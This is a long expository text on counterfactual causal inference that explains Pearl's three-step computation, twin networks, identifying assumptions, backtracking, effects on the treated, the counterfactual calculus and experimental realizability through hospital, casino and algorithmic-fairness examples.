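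The theorem is also consistent with experiments settling some counterfactual questions. A collapse requires them to settle every one, so the absence of a collapse means only that at least one stays open. Ibeling and Icard's proof shows that, outside a meager set, the open questions include what share of people a treatment helps and how often an outcome would have been different given what happened. Even for these questions, the data may narrow the answer to a range.

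"Almost every" does not mean that collapse is rare among the things people study. Collapse has probability zero when models are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, but people build light switches and calculators to do the same thing each time, which puts them close to the exceptions. The same reasoning doesn't apply to patients, because nobody designed them to respond the same way each time.

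### Narrower groups are still groups

If the hospital looked up patients of the same age with the same blood tests, it would still give the family a figure for a group. Researchers call the average effect in such a group the conditional average treatment effect. This average can hide large differences between people. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* gives another example, in which ten people have the same recorded traits. Five of them gain 1 from treatment and the other five lose 0.8, so the average effect is 0.1, which seems a reason to treat them all even though treatment harms half of them.

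Methods for estimating these averages have often come with the label "individual treatment effects". Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, objects that there is nothing necessarily individual about them. In Vegetabile's simulated population, a treatment changes a person's outcome by

1 + w + z

where w is a trait that the researcher has measured and z is one that nobody has. Both average zero, and z varies three times as much as w. If the correlation between them is −1/3, then z falls by 1 on average whenever w rises by 1. The two cancel, and the average effect is exactly 1 at every value of w. A researcher would conclude that the treatment works equally well for everyone. In fact the effects on individuals have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the treatment makes about 36% of people worse off.

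Better statistics would not reveal what would have happened to one unit. Vegetabile ran 1,000 simulations of 2,500 people each, with a correlation of −0.3, close to the cancelling value. The estimates of the conditional average were accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.013, but they were still estimates of an average.

Measuring z as well would solve the problem in this population, because w and z together determine the effect. In general, for an outcome like survival, more detailed measurements reveal the make-up of a narrower group only when everyone in it has the same outcome under at least one of the two treatments. If everybody with a certain profile dies without the drug, then it saved every treated survivor with that profile. If 40% survive without it and 60% with it, the group could have the make-up of either subgroup in the table, however many traits its members share. If the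 profile is so detailed that it fits only one patient, the hospital has seen only one of that patient's two possible outcomes.

### Marginal, joint and individual questions

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* orders information from marginal to joint to individual, which gives a way to check whether a trial is enough to answer a particular question.

| What we need to know | Examples of questions | Is a randomised trial enough? |
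|---|---|---|
| Marginal: how each potential outcome is distributed by itself | How much does the treatment raise the recovery rate? How does it change median survival? | Yes |
| Joint: how the potential outcomes go together in the same people | What share of patients does it help or harm? How often was the treatment the reason that a treated patient recovered? | Not usually; we also need an assumption about how the two outcomes are related |
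| Individual: both outcomes of one unit | What would have happened to this patient? | Not usually; we need a stronger assumption that links this patient's actual outcome to the other one |

Questions that sound alike can differ in whether they are marginal or joint. Imbens and Rubin imagine four patients who would live 1, 6, 1 and 8 more years on a drug and 7, 5, 5 and 7 more years after surgery. How much surgery raises median survival is a marginal question. The median is 3.5 years on the drug and 6 years after surgery, so the increase is 2.5 years. The median gain per patient is a joint question, because we have to subtract within each patient before taking the median. The gains are 6, −1, 4 and −1 years, and their median is 1.5. With averages the two calculations always agree, and Holland's statistical solution relies on this.

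The notation does not always show which row a quantity belongs in. The average effect among people who actually took a treatment includes the term E(Y_0 | X = 1), their average outcome had they not taken it. In Pearl's notation, this term is classed as a counterfactual because it combines a hypothetical outcome with an actual choice. Wu and Wang call it marginal because it requires only the distribution of Y_0 within that group, not the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1.

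P(y_x | x′, y′) usually belongs in the joint row. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses "group causal effect" for the average of Y_1 − Y_0 among units with the same treatment, and "individual causal effect" for the average among units with the same treatment and the same outcome. The name "individual causal effect" fits models A and B, where treatment and outcome together reveal U. It fits the headaches less well, because the one-third chance that yesterday's headache would have gone anyway is a proportion of 30 people.

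The family would be in the same position if their relative had died after treatment in the second subgroup of the table. Someone who knew the complete joint distribution could tell them that 30 of every 40 such patients would have lived without the treatment, but not whether their relative was one of the 30.

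## Computing a counterfactual for one unit from a full causal model

To answer the family's question, we would need the hospital's full structural causal model, with its functions and the distribution of its background factors as well as its diagram. Given such a model, Pearl computes what would have happened to one unit in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to the unit to work out its U, or how probable each possible U is.
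2. Action: replace the function for X with the hypothetical value, as do(x) does.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the changed model, using the U from the first step.

Suppose researchers randomise the dose X of a drug, and a patient's health score afterwards is

Y = 0.5X + U

where U is independent of X and has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One patient received a dose of 2 and scored 3. To find the score at a dose of 4, we first solve 3 = 0.5 × 2 + U, which gives U = 2. We then set the dose to 4 and get 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. The interventional mean at that dose is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The answers differ because this patient scored one point above the average for the dose, and the three steps carry that point over.

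Several values of U often fit what happened, and abduction then gives a probability for each. The one-third chance that yesterday's headache would have gone away without aspirin was calculated this way.

If every function in the model is linear, there is a shortcut. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, gives the formula

E[Y_x | e] = E[Y | e] + τ(x − E[X | e])

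where e is whatever we know about the unit and τ is the average effect of raising X by one. For the patient above, this is 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 4. The formula also works when e leaves U uncertain. In one of Pearl's examples, education affects salary only through skill. Measure each from its average, and suppose that skill = education + U and salary = skill, where education and U are independent and vary equally. An employee has a skill of 2. Our best guess is that education and U contributed 1 each, so with an education of 3 this employee would have had a skill of 4 and a salary of 4. The do-expression E[salary | do(education = 3), skill = 2] gives 2, because it describes people whose skill would be 2 after an education of 3.

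### Two worlds in one graph

Abduction can take a lot of computing. Background factors that are independent in the population usually become dependent once we know the outcome, like flu and broken legs among the patients on the ward, so we have to work out their joint distribution. Alexander Balke and Pearl found a way around this in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), which combines their idea with neural networks, describes the construction. We copy the model, let both copies share the same background factors, and delete the arrows into the hypothetical X in the second copy. The result is a twin network, which for the drug looks like this:

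X → Y ← U → Y* ← X*

The starred variables belong to the imagined world. We enter X = 2, Y = 3 and X* = 4, and any standard algorithm for computing probabilities in a graph gives the distribution of Y*. The larger graph makes the computation harder. Exact algorithms take time that grows exponentially with a graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a simple tree. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. The time for a counterfactual query is therefore at worst roughly the square of the time for an ordinary query.

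We can also use a twin network to check what information matters. In the salary example, someone might think that once we know an employee's skill, their actual education is irrelevant to what they would have earned with a different education. But the twin network contains the path

education → skill ← U → skill* → salary*

and knowing the skill opens it, because two arrowheads meet there. Of two employees with a skill of 2, one with an education of 2 must have U = 0 and would have earned 3 with an education of 3. One with an average education, 0, must have U = 2 and would have earned 5.

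### A rival model that fits every experiment

The patient's score of 4 depends on the function we assumed. Here is a different one:

Y = 0.5X + 1 + (U − 1) if X is 3 or less

Y = 0.5X + 1 − (U − 1) if X is more than 3

Up to a dose of 3 this is the same function as before. Above 3, a patient's deviation from the average changes sign. Patients sensitive to the drug, for example, might do better than others on low doses and worse on high ones. Our patient still has U = 2, but at a dose of 4 the score would have been 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

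No trial can tell the two models apart. U − 1 is normally distributed around zero, so reversing its sign leaves its distribution unchanged. In both models, therefore, scores at any dose X have mean 0.5X + 1 and standard deviation 1. The two pill models that agreed on every experiment relied on the same symmetry, but in a coin toss. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, also from 1994, Balke and Pearl concluded that a single answer requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

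### Assumptions that settle the answer

Researchers usually get to a single answer by restricting the functions.

Additive noise, the strongest of the common restrictions, means that the outcome is some function of X plus U, so changing the dose from 2 to 4 changes every patient's score by the same amount. Pearl calls this "effect homogeneity" in linear models and warns that it may exclude applications where subgroups differ a lot. A trial can refute additive noise by showing that scores vary more at a dose of 4 than at a dose of 2, since some patients must then respond differently from others. But if scores vary equally at both doses, additive noise may still be false, as it is in the rival model.

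A weaker restriction is that the outcome rises with a single background factor U at every value of X, so every unit keeps its rank. In Holland's arithmetic example, the child with the best score on the standard programme would also have had the best score on the new one. The new programme could help strong pupils more than weak ones, but it could not help weak pupils enough for them to overtake strong ones. Our patient's score of 3 is one standard deviation above the average for a dose of 2, so at a dose of 4 it would also be one standard deviation above the average. If the standard deviation at that dose were 2, the score would be the average of 3 plus 2, which is 5.

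A trial with one randomised treatment and one numerical outcome cannot refute rank preservation, because we can always write down a model that produces the observed distribution of outcomes at each dose and in which everybody keeps their rank. For a yes-or-no outcome, rank preservation implies that the treatment either harms no one or helps no one, and a trial cannot refute that either.

The weakest of the three is that the function is one-to-one. Patients with different values of U have different scores at any given dose, so the dose and score determine U exactly. This is enough for abduction, but it doesn't determine the prediction, because the rival model is also one-to-one.

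| Restriction on the function | What it means for patients | Score had the dose been 4 | What a trial of the drug can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | The dose changes everyone's score by the same amount | 4 | Can refute it, cannot confirm it |
| Score rises with U at every dose | Everyone keeps their rank | 4 | Can neither refute nor confirm it |
| One-to-one | The dose and the score together reveal U | 4, 2 or something else | Can neither refute nor confirm it |

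The problem with one-to-one functions affects world models, which are AI systems that predict the consequences of actions. Some of them generate an outcome from random noise. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that recovering the noise behind an actual outcome and reusing it with another action gives no unique answer, even if the model predicts every action's outcomes perfectly. We can relabel the noise differently for each action without changing any prediction, and each relabelling pairs the actual outcome with a different alternative.

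### Separating the choice from the evidence

An ordinary structural causal model combines its testable and untestable parts in one function. Changing 0.5X to 0.6X in the drug model changes what a trial would show, but keeps the untestable assumption that patients keep their rank. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* proposes a way to write the two parts separately.

Each unit gets a list of outcomes, one for every dose, instead of a single number U. Researchers can use a trial to estimate the distribution of outcomes at each dose, so that part of the model is testable, but the analyst has to choose how a unit's position in one distribution relates to its position in another. In practice, the analyst gives each unit a standard normal score for every dose, decides how the scores at different doses correlate, and converts each score into the outcome with the same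 rank at that dose.

Let ρ be the correlation between a patient's scores at doses 2 and 4. Trial results are the same for every ρ. Our patient scored one standard deviation above average at dose 2, so the expected outcome at dose 4 is 3 + ρ. This is the original answer of 4 if ρ = 1 and the rival's answer of 2 if ρ = −1. If ρ = 0, the actual outcome gives no information about the other one, and the answer is the interventional mean of 3.

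The paper's example is a trial in which the average outcome at dose t is 10 sin(πt/14) and the standard deviation is 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5, about 2.8 below average. The average at a dose of 6 is about 9.7. At that dose, Alice would have had an outcome of 6.9 if patients keep their ranks, or 12.6 if the ranks reverse. A third version, in which outcomes are more strongly correlated at closer doses, gives a range centred on about 8.0.

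The method works for models without cycles or hidden confounding, and the analyst must already have the causal diagram. If there are more variables, the choice of correlations must also be consistent with the diagram. The method doesn't show which choice is right, but a reader can see what the analyst chose, and the analyst can change it without fitting the trial data again.

### Recent methods and what they assume

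Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, still assume additive noise but no longer assume that the diagram is known. They prove that if the noise is additive and every variable is observed, the diagram and the distribution of the data determine each unit's counterfactual, so the remaining uncertainty is over which diagram is right. If nobody had randomised X in our example and X also had a normal distribution, a model in which Y affects X, also with additive noise, would fit the data equally well. In that model, setting X to 4 would leave the unit's Y at 3. CAFE is meant to report both 4 and 3 as values of Y, weighted by how plausible each diagram is given the data and a prior.

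Han and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated datasets in which they knew each unit's true counterfactual. On six of seven benchmark datasets with additive noise, it had the lowest average error of the eight methods they compared. On a dataset with many confounders, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the next best method. On one of the harder datasets, though, its error was 1.20, not much better than the 1.37 from assuming the outcome would not have changed. These tests don't show whether additive noise holds in a real application, but Han and colleagues also report good results in manufacturing and viticulture settings that depart from their training assumptions.

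Additive noise and rank preservation both fail when the same disturbance has opposite effects in different circumstances. A slight push might help a robot open a door from one angle and hinder it from another. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) allows such reversals. It starts from one-to-one functions and shows with a small example that these are not enough. Suppose U is normal with mean zero, and sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. The models Y = U and Y = sgn(X)U then produce the same data distribution, but a unit with X = 1 and Y = y would have had Y = y at X = −1 under the first model and Y = −y under the second.

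Two models that fit the same data can assign different values of U to the same unit. Tan and colleagues' extra condition is that the rule for converting one model's U into the other's is the same at every X. Models that meet this condition agree on every counterfactual. In the example, the condition fails because the rule changes from U to −U when X changes sign. They prove that, among one-to-one models with the same causal order and the same data, the condition holds exactly when the models differ only in how they label U. The theorem does not determine whether the true model is in the group with Y = U or the group with Y = sgn(X)U, so somebody still has to decide that.

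Tan and colleagues also built a system that learns where the sign reverses. In simulations with reversals, its mean squared error was 0.16 or 0.10, depending on the type of reversal, compared with about 0.73 and 0.59 for the other methods. It got the direction right about 97% of the time. But if U is symmetric, reversals can't be detected from the data, so any success in such cases must come from biases built into the system. In a simulated pushing task with few reversals, a simple linear model had a lower error than their system (0.0017 against 0.0027).

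*Counterfactual World Models* relies on physics instead. Suppose a boat heads north while an unseen current pushes it, and we want to know where it would have ended up had it headed east. The method takes the place where the boat actually ended up and adds the difference between the world model's predictions for the two headings:

estimate = actual outcome + prediction for other action − prediction for actual action

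For our patient this gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, the same answer as with additive noise. The paper derives approximate additivity from the assumption that the action and the disturbance are separate forces. Over a short time, each force changes the other's effect only by first moving the object. The share of the disturbance's variance that the estimate misses therefore shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no method using the same information can in general improve on this rate.

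On four simulators, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes before the correction and 86–96% after it. In another test, the researchers looked for the action that would have reached a goal in a past episode. Their method found it in 35–69% of episodes, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but could not see the actual outcome.

The method can fail when objects collide, or when a disturbance multiplies the action instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only 70% of any command. Such problems often show up in ordinary data as outcomes that vary more under some actions than others, but equal variation does not rule them out. If the rival drug model were true, the correction would have four times the mean squared error of ignoring the patient's outcome and predicting the average. To find out whether the method fails,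 we would need a simulator, repeated trials under the same disturbance, or knowledge of how the disturbance acts.

### Changing the past instead of the functions

So far, "had X been x" has meant that something sets X from outside while the background factors stay as they were. Under another reading, all the functions stay the same and the background factors are supposed to have been different. Philosophers call this backtracking, because we trace the change back to its causes. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) formalize this reading for structural causal models in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*.

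Their numerical example fits a story about a flood. Let

rain = U₁

river level = rain + U₂

damage = rain + river level + U₃

where U₂ might be snowmelt and U₃ the state of people's houses. One day the rain was 1, the river level 2 and the damage 2, so the background factors were 1, 1 and −1. How much damage would there have been if the river level had been 3?

| How the river comes to be at 3 | Rain | Damage |
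|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens a dam (an intervention) | 1 | 3 |
| More snowmelt | 1 | 3 |
| More rain | 2 | 4 |
| Half more snowmelt, half more rain | 1.5 | 3.5 |

More snowmelt gives the same damage as the intervention because snowmelt affects damage only through the river, while more rain gives a different amount because rain also causes damage directly.

To choose between these answers, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a distribution P(U* | U), which describes how plausible each alternative set of background factors is, given the actual ones. If changes of the same size in rain and snowmelt are equally plausible, the most likely answer is 3.5. If rain is much less likely than snowmelt to have been different, the answer moves towards 3. Their procedure then has three steps, like Pearl's. We update U and U* together, using both what happened and the supposition that the river was at 3, keep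 only the result for U*, and predict the damage with the original functions.

The data don't determine P(U* | U), so it is another choice the analyst has to defend. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) also lets the analyst choose which background factors may change. In the flood example, letting the state of the houses change only makes the answer less certain, so there is no reason to allow it. If no other background factor may change either, the river cannot reach 3 and the question has no answer. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) likewise finds that we can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by fixing more variables.

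De Aguas and Jullum also tested how much the answer depends on the chosen link between actual and alternative background factors. Using a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, they asked how often a change that turned a "no" into a "yes" would have included having at least a bachelor's degree. When they dropped the link and kept only the separate distributions of actual and alternative outcomes, the answer could be anything from 0 to 100% in 16 of 18 settings.

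Backtracking can make an imagined situation more realistic. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a bus that brakes suddenly, causing a passenger, Tom, to fall and injure another, Jerry. An intervention would keep Tom standing despite the braking, which may be physically impossible and probably never appears in any data. Hao and colleagues instead let the bus slow down gradually, but change earlier events only as much as needed to make the situation plausible.

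The two readings suit different questions. In the psychology experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, people are more likely to backtrack when a question is about the causes of the imagined change, and most do not when it is about the effects. Backtracking also cannot distinguish cause from effect. Suppose one model has X = U and Y = X, and another has Y = U and X = Y. In both, X and Y equal U, so the models give the same backtracking answers, but setting X changes Y only in the first.

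Backtracking would mislead the family. At a hospital where doctors mostly treat severely ill patients, a patient who had not received the treatment would probably have been less ill, and so more likely to recover. The family wants to know what would have happened if the patient had been just as ill but had not received the treatment, and Pearl's three steps compute this.

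## Counterfactual questions that a causal diagram or an experiment can settle

Pearl's three steps need the model's functions, which a hospital rarely knows. It is more likely to have a causal diagram, its own records and perhaps a trial. These are enough to answer some questions about what would have happened if people had taken a different action, but not the family's question.

### The effect on the people who got the treatment

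If the hospital wants to know how much the treatment helped the patients who got it, it has to compare how they did with how they would have done without treatment. The difference is called the effect of treatment on the treated. It includes the term P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1), which we can't write with do(·).

In the severity example, the diagram is enough to work it out. Among equally ill patients, the doctors' decision has nothing to do with how a patient would do untreated. The severe patients whom the doctors treated would therefore have recovered at the same rate as the severe patients they didn't treat, which is 30%, and the mild ones at 80%. Since 80% of the treated patients were severely ill,

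P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40

In general, if Z contains everything we need to adjust for,

P(y_x | x′) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x′)

This is the adjustment formula, except that we weight the recovery rates by the mix of patients who actually got x′ instead of the mix of all patients.

| Patients | Recover with treatment | Recover without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors treated | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
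| Those the doctors did not treat | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The effect is larger among the treated because the doctors mostly chose severe patients, whom the treatment helps more. The 0.18 is the relevant figure for a hospital considering giving up the treatment, and the 0.12 is the relevant figure for one considering extending it to the remaining patients.

If nobody had recorded severity, the hospital could still get the 0.40 by combining a trial with its records. The trial shows that 0.55 of all patients recover if nobody gets the treatment. The records show that half of the patients went untreated and that 0.70 of them recovered, which accounts for 0.35 of the 0.55. The treated half must account for the remaining 0.20, so 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 of them would have recovered without treatment. Shpitser and Pearl (2007) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*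 that this subtraction works for any treatment with two values, whatever the diagram looks like. It doesn't work with three doses, because it leaves two groups whose contributions we can't separate.

### Which counterfactuals follow from experiments

Shpitser and Pearl also answered the more general question of which counterfactual probabilities we can compute if we know the causal diagram and the result of every possible experiment on its variables.

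Their method begins like a twin network, but with one copy of the diagram for each world in the question. It then merges points that must stand for the same quantity. For example, treatment can't change how ill a patient was on arrival, so severity needs only one point. Next, it groups the variables that are connected by hidden causes. The answer can't be computed if a variable that feeds directly into one of these groups must take two different values there.

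The simplest such case is the pair Y_0 and Y_1 for the same patient. These outcomes share the hidden causes of recovery, so they are in one group, and the treatment must take both values, 0 and 1, within that group. The two pill models that predicted the same result for every experiment have this structure.

A similar conflict arises for the effect on the treated when there are three doses and a hidden confounder. The confounder puts the dose a patient actually took in the same group as the imagined outcome, but the actual dose might be high while the imagined outcome depends on a low one. The same conflict arises when the treatment has two values, and the effect can then be computed only by the subtraction.

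Measuring an intermediate step can remove the conflict. In the smoking example, the gene that might cause both smoking and cancer was hidden, but smoking caused cancer only through tar. Suppose that people smoke heavily, lightly or not at all. What share of the heavy smokers would have got cancer if they had smoked lightly? They would have had light smokers' amounts of tar but their own genes, so

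P(y_x | x′) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x′, z)

Here x is light smoking, x′ is heavy smoking and z is the amount of tar. The first factor is the distribution of tar among light smokers, and the second is the cancer rate at each level of tar among people who actually smoke heavily. Cancer now depends directly on tar, which takes only one value at a time. Averaging this formula over people's actual smoking levels gives the front-door formula.

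The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl replied that we need to analyze counterfactuals to find out which ones are testable and what we would have to assume to test the others. For example, if we can justifiably assume that a model is linear, experiments determine all of its counterfactuals.

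### Three rules for several worlds

Shpitser and Pearl's method is an algorithm. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) gives rules that we can apply by hand, like those of the do-calculus. In these rules, called the counterfactual calculus, every variable has its own subscript.

The consistency rule is for adding or dropping an intervention that makes no difference because the variable has that value anyway. In its simplest form,

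P(Y_x = y, X = x) = P(Y = y, X = x)

If someone was going to take an aspirin, ordering them to take it changes nothing. This rule holds for every diagram.

The independence rule is for adding or dropping an observation, which may come from a different world:

P(y_r | x_t, w) = P(y_r | w)

provided that W d-separates Y_r from X_t in a graph that covers all the worlds in the expression. The subscripts r and t are interventions, and the variables in W may have subscripts of their own.

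The exclusion rule is for adding or dropping an intervention that can't reach the outcome:

P(y_xz, w) = P(y_z, w)

provided that X is not a direct or indirect cause of Y after we delete the arrows into Z. For example, once somebody has set the amount of tar in a person's lungs, setting how much the person smokes has no further effect on cancer.

The formula for the effect on the treated takes three lines:

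P(y_x | x′) = Σ_z P(y_x | x′, z) P(z | x′)

= Σ_z P(y_x | x, z) P(z | x′)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x′)

The first line is ordinary probability. In the second, we use the independence rule to drop x′ and again to put x in its place. In the third, we use the consistency rule to remove the subscript.

To check the independence, we draw a graph with only the variables in the expression and the causes that still affect them after the intervention. In the hospital example, these are severity, the doctors' decision and Y_x, with arrows from severity to the other two. There is no arrow from the decision to Y_x, because Y_x is the outcome when somebody sets the treatment to x whatever the doctors decide. Conditioning on severity blocks the only path between the decision and Y_x, so they are independent given severity. If a variable appears in two versions, such as Y_0 and Y_1, we add a hidden cause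 that they share. Correa and Bareinboim call the resulting graph an ancestral multi-world network.

A twin network would miss some independences that this graph shows. Suppose we add age to the hospital diagram and assume that it affects treatment and recovery only through severity. Once we know how ill a patient is, the patient's age gives no further information about Y_0. But the twin network has separate points for actual and imagined severity, and so contains the path

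age ← U → age* → severity* → recovery*

The two severities are the same, so knowing one means knowing the other. But knowing actual severity does not block this path, so age still seems relevant. Correa and Bareinboim's graph has only one point for severity, so knowing severity blocks the path from age to Y_0. They prove that if d-separation fails in their graph, the diagram doesn't guarantee independence.

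The do-calculus is a special case of the counterfactual calculus. Its rule for exchanging an action and an observation, for example, combines independence and consistency. If chance decides who gets a treatment, then Y_x is independent of X, so

P(Y_x = y) = P(Y_x = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | X = x)

*Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) explains that an earlier set of rules, the potential outcome calculus, can derive some equalities that we can't express with do(·). But those rules work only for certain patterns of interventions, while Correa and Bareinboim's allow any mixture.

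Correa and Bareinboim also prove that their rules are complete. If the diagram and the available observational and experimental distributions determine a counterfactual probability, the rules and ordinary probability can derive it. This completeness can't extend to datasets that each cover only some of the variables, so the rules would also fail on the three surveys of sleep, lunch and coffee.

### Recording what people would have chosen

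In all these derivations, researchers compute a counterfactual from observational or experimental data, but sometimes they can measure it instead. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) explain how in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, using an invented casino as an example.

The casino has two slot machines that can sense whether a gambler is drunk. It has learned which machine gamblers choose, depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and it sets the chances of winning accordingly. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally common.

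| Gambler | Machines blinking? | Gambler's own choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. An inspector assigns random gamblers to random machines and finds that they win 30% of the time on each, so the casino passes. But gamblers who choose their own machine win only 15% of the time on each. Neither result gives a reason to prefer one machine to the other.

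Suppose somebody stops each gambler just before they play, notes which machine they were about to use, and tosses a coin to decide which one they use. Those who were about to play machine 1 win 15% of the time on machine 1 and 45% of the time on machine 2. Those who were about to play machine 2 win 45% of the time on machine 1 and 15% of the time on machine 2. So gamblers should play the machine they were not about to use, and they can learn this without knowing that drunkenness or blinking lights matter.

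With two machines, the subtraction would also have given the 45%. It fails in the four-machine casino of Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*. There, gamblers who choose for themselves win 20% of the time, and those whom the inspector sends to random machines win 40%. For any one machine, the records show how often the people who chose it win, but not how often the other three groups would win on it, and the inspector's 40% gives only one equation for those three rates. We can measure all three if we randomise separately among gamblers with the same intention. For example, those who are about to play the first machine win 20% of the time on it, and 60%, 50% and 30% on the others. Forney and colleagues prove that this method measures the effect of treatment on the treated for any number of options.

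A hospital could do the same by having doctors write down whether they would treat each patient before a coin toss determines the treatment. Among patients whom the doctors meant to treat but who went untreated because of the toss, 40% would recover. The hospital would not have to record severity, but it would have to assume that doctors write down what they would really have done. A doctor who knows that a coin toss will determine the treatment may think less carefully.

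### Showing one mechanism something different

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) generalises this idea. An ordinary randomised trial replaces a unit's natural value of X, and everything that depends on X responds to the new value. In counterfactual randomisation, the experimenter changes the value of X for only some of its direct effects, and can still record the natural value.

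In one example, an AI system issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect how fast people drive, for instance if other drivers react differently to a red car. To isolate the direct effect of colour on the ticket, the auditors need to know how often blue cars would get tickets if the system saw them as red but they were driven just as they are.

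The auditors can measure the direct effect of a car's colour on ticketing by editing the video. If they turn a blue car red in the footage, the system receives "red" while the speed remains that of a blue car. Suppose that 10% of blue cars get tickets from the original footage and 13% from the edited footage. Then seeing red instead of blue directly raises the ticket rate by 3 percentage points. This method assumes that the edited pixels contain everything the system can learn about the colour, and that the editing changes nothing else the system responds to. A trial that gives drivers red or blue cars at random doesn't show the direct effect, because it changes both the colour and the driving. The auditors also can't derive the effect from the trial if something unmeasured, such as an obstacle in the road, affects both the speed and the system's decision.

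### Which distributions can an experiment sample?

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions would produce samples from it. An experimenter can pick a new unit at random, record a variable, randomise it in the ordinary way or, where the setting allows, use counterfactual randomisation.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's main assumption is that each unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. After a patient has reacted to one dose of a drug, we can't see how the same patient would have reacted to a different dose. An antidote might reverse the reaction, but the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so Raghavan and Bareinboim treat a second attempt as a new unit with an unknown u.

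Given a diagram, a target distribution and a list of feasible actions, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the variables in order, with causes before effects, and pick a new unit at random.
2. For the first variable, work out what each part of the target requires. Some mechanisms may have to receive its natural value, and others a particular fixed value.
3. If one mechanism would have to receive two different values, or if the feasible actions can't supply what is required, report failure.
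4. Otherwise carry out the randomisations. If a random device gives a value other than the required one, discard the unit and start again with a new one.
5. Record the variable if it is part of the target, and go on to the next variable.

A unit that gets through every variable provides one sample. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm succeeds whenever the distribution is realizable.

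In the hospital, suppose the target is the joint distribution of the doctors' decision X and the outcome without treatment Y_0. An experiment must then record the doctors' natural decision and observe the same patient's recovery without treatment. It can do both if the doctors write down their decision before the coin toss. If the target also includes the actual outcome Y, the experiment must also observe recovery under whatever the doctors decided. The algorithm then fails, because every patient they decided to treat would have to be both treated and untreated. The family's question needs this second distribution because it takes the actual outcome into account.

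If experimenters could use counterfactual randomisation on every arrow separately, a simple test would show whether the target distribution is realizable. We list the variables in the target and all their causes that still matter, and label each with its world. The distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears on the list in two versions.

For example, suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. It wants to know whether applicants of one race who passed the admissions screening but were refused a scholarship would still have been refused one had they been of another race. Answering this requires the admissions decision under one race and the scholarship decision under another, for the same applicant. The two models process the application separately, so staff can send each a copy with a name that suggests a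 different race. If both models relied on a single score computed from the application, the experiment would be impossible because it would require two versions of that score.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 classifiers for this example. When they trained the classifiers to be fair by ordinary interventional measures, nearly half had a gap of more than 5 percentage points on the counterfactual measure. When they trained them on the counterfactual measure itself, nearly all met the requirement. The example assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race, which is more plausible for highly standardised applications.

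Software that learns by trial and error could also use realizability. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) use it to define which counterfactual actions the software can take, given what it can manipulate. They then remove redundant and inferior actions while always keeping a best one.

Holland's fundamental problem follows from the assumption that a unit goes through each mechanism only once. Getting both Y_1 and Y_0 for the same patient would require two versions of recovery, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. The same assumption also determines which other combinations are out of reach, and it allows many that involve two worlds, such as the two decisions about one applicant.

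### Where data and diagrams stop

Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, divide the counterfactual layer of Pearl's hierarchy into distributions that experiments could sample, at least in principle, and distributions that no experiment can sample.

A diagram often lets us compute something we haven't measured, as when the hospital worked out the effect of an intervention from its records. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give an algorithm that takes a diagram and any collection of observational, experimental and counterfactual datasets, and finds a formula for a counterfactual probability whenever one exists. However, they also prove that no formula exists for any counterfactual that isn't measurable, even with data on all those that are.

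A counterfactual probability is therefore identifiable from some combination of data exactly when an experiment could, in principle, sample it directly. The hospital could get the 0.40 from its records without running such an experiment, but only because a possible trial that recorded the doctors' decisions on paper would have measured it.

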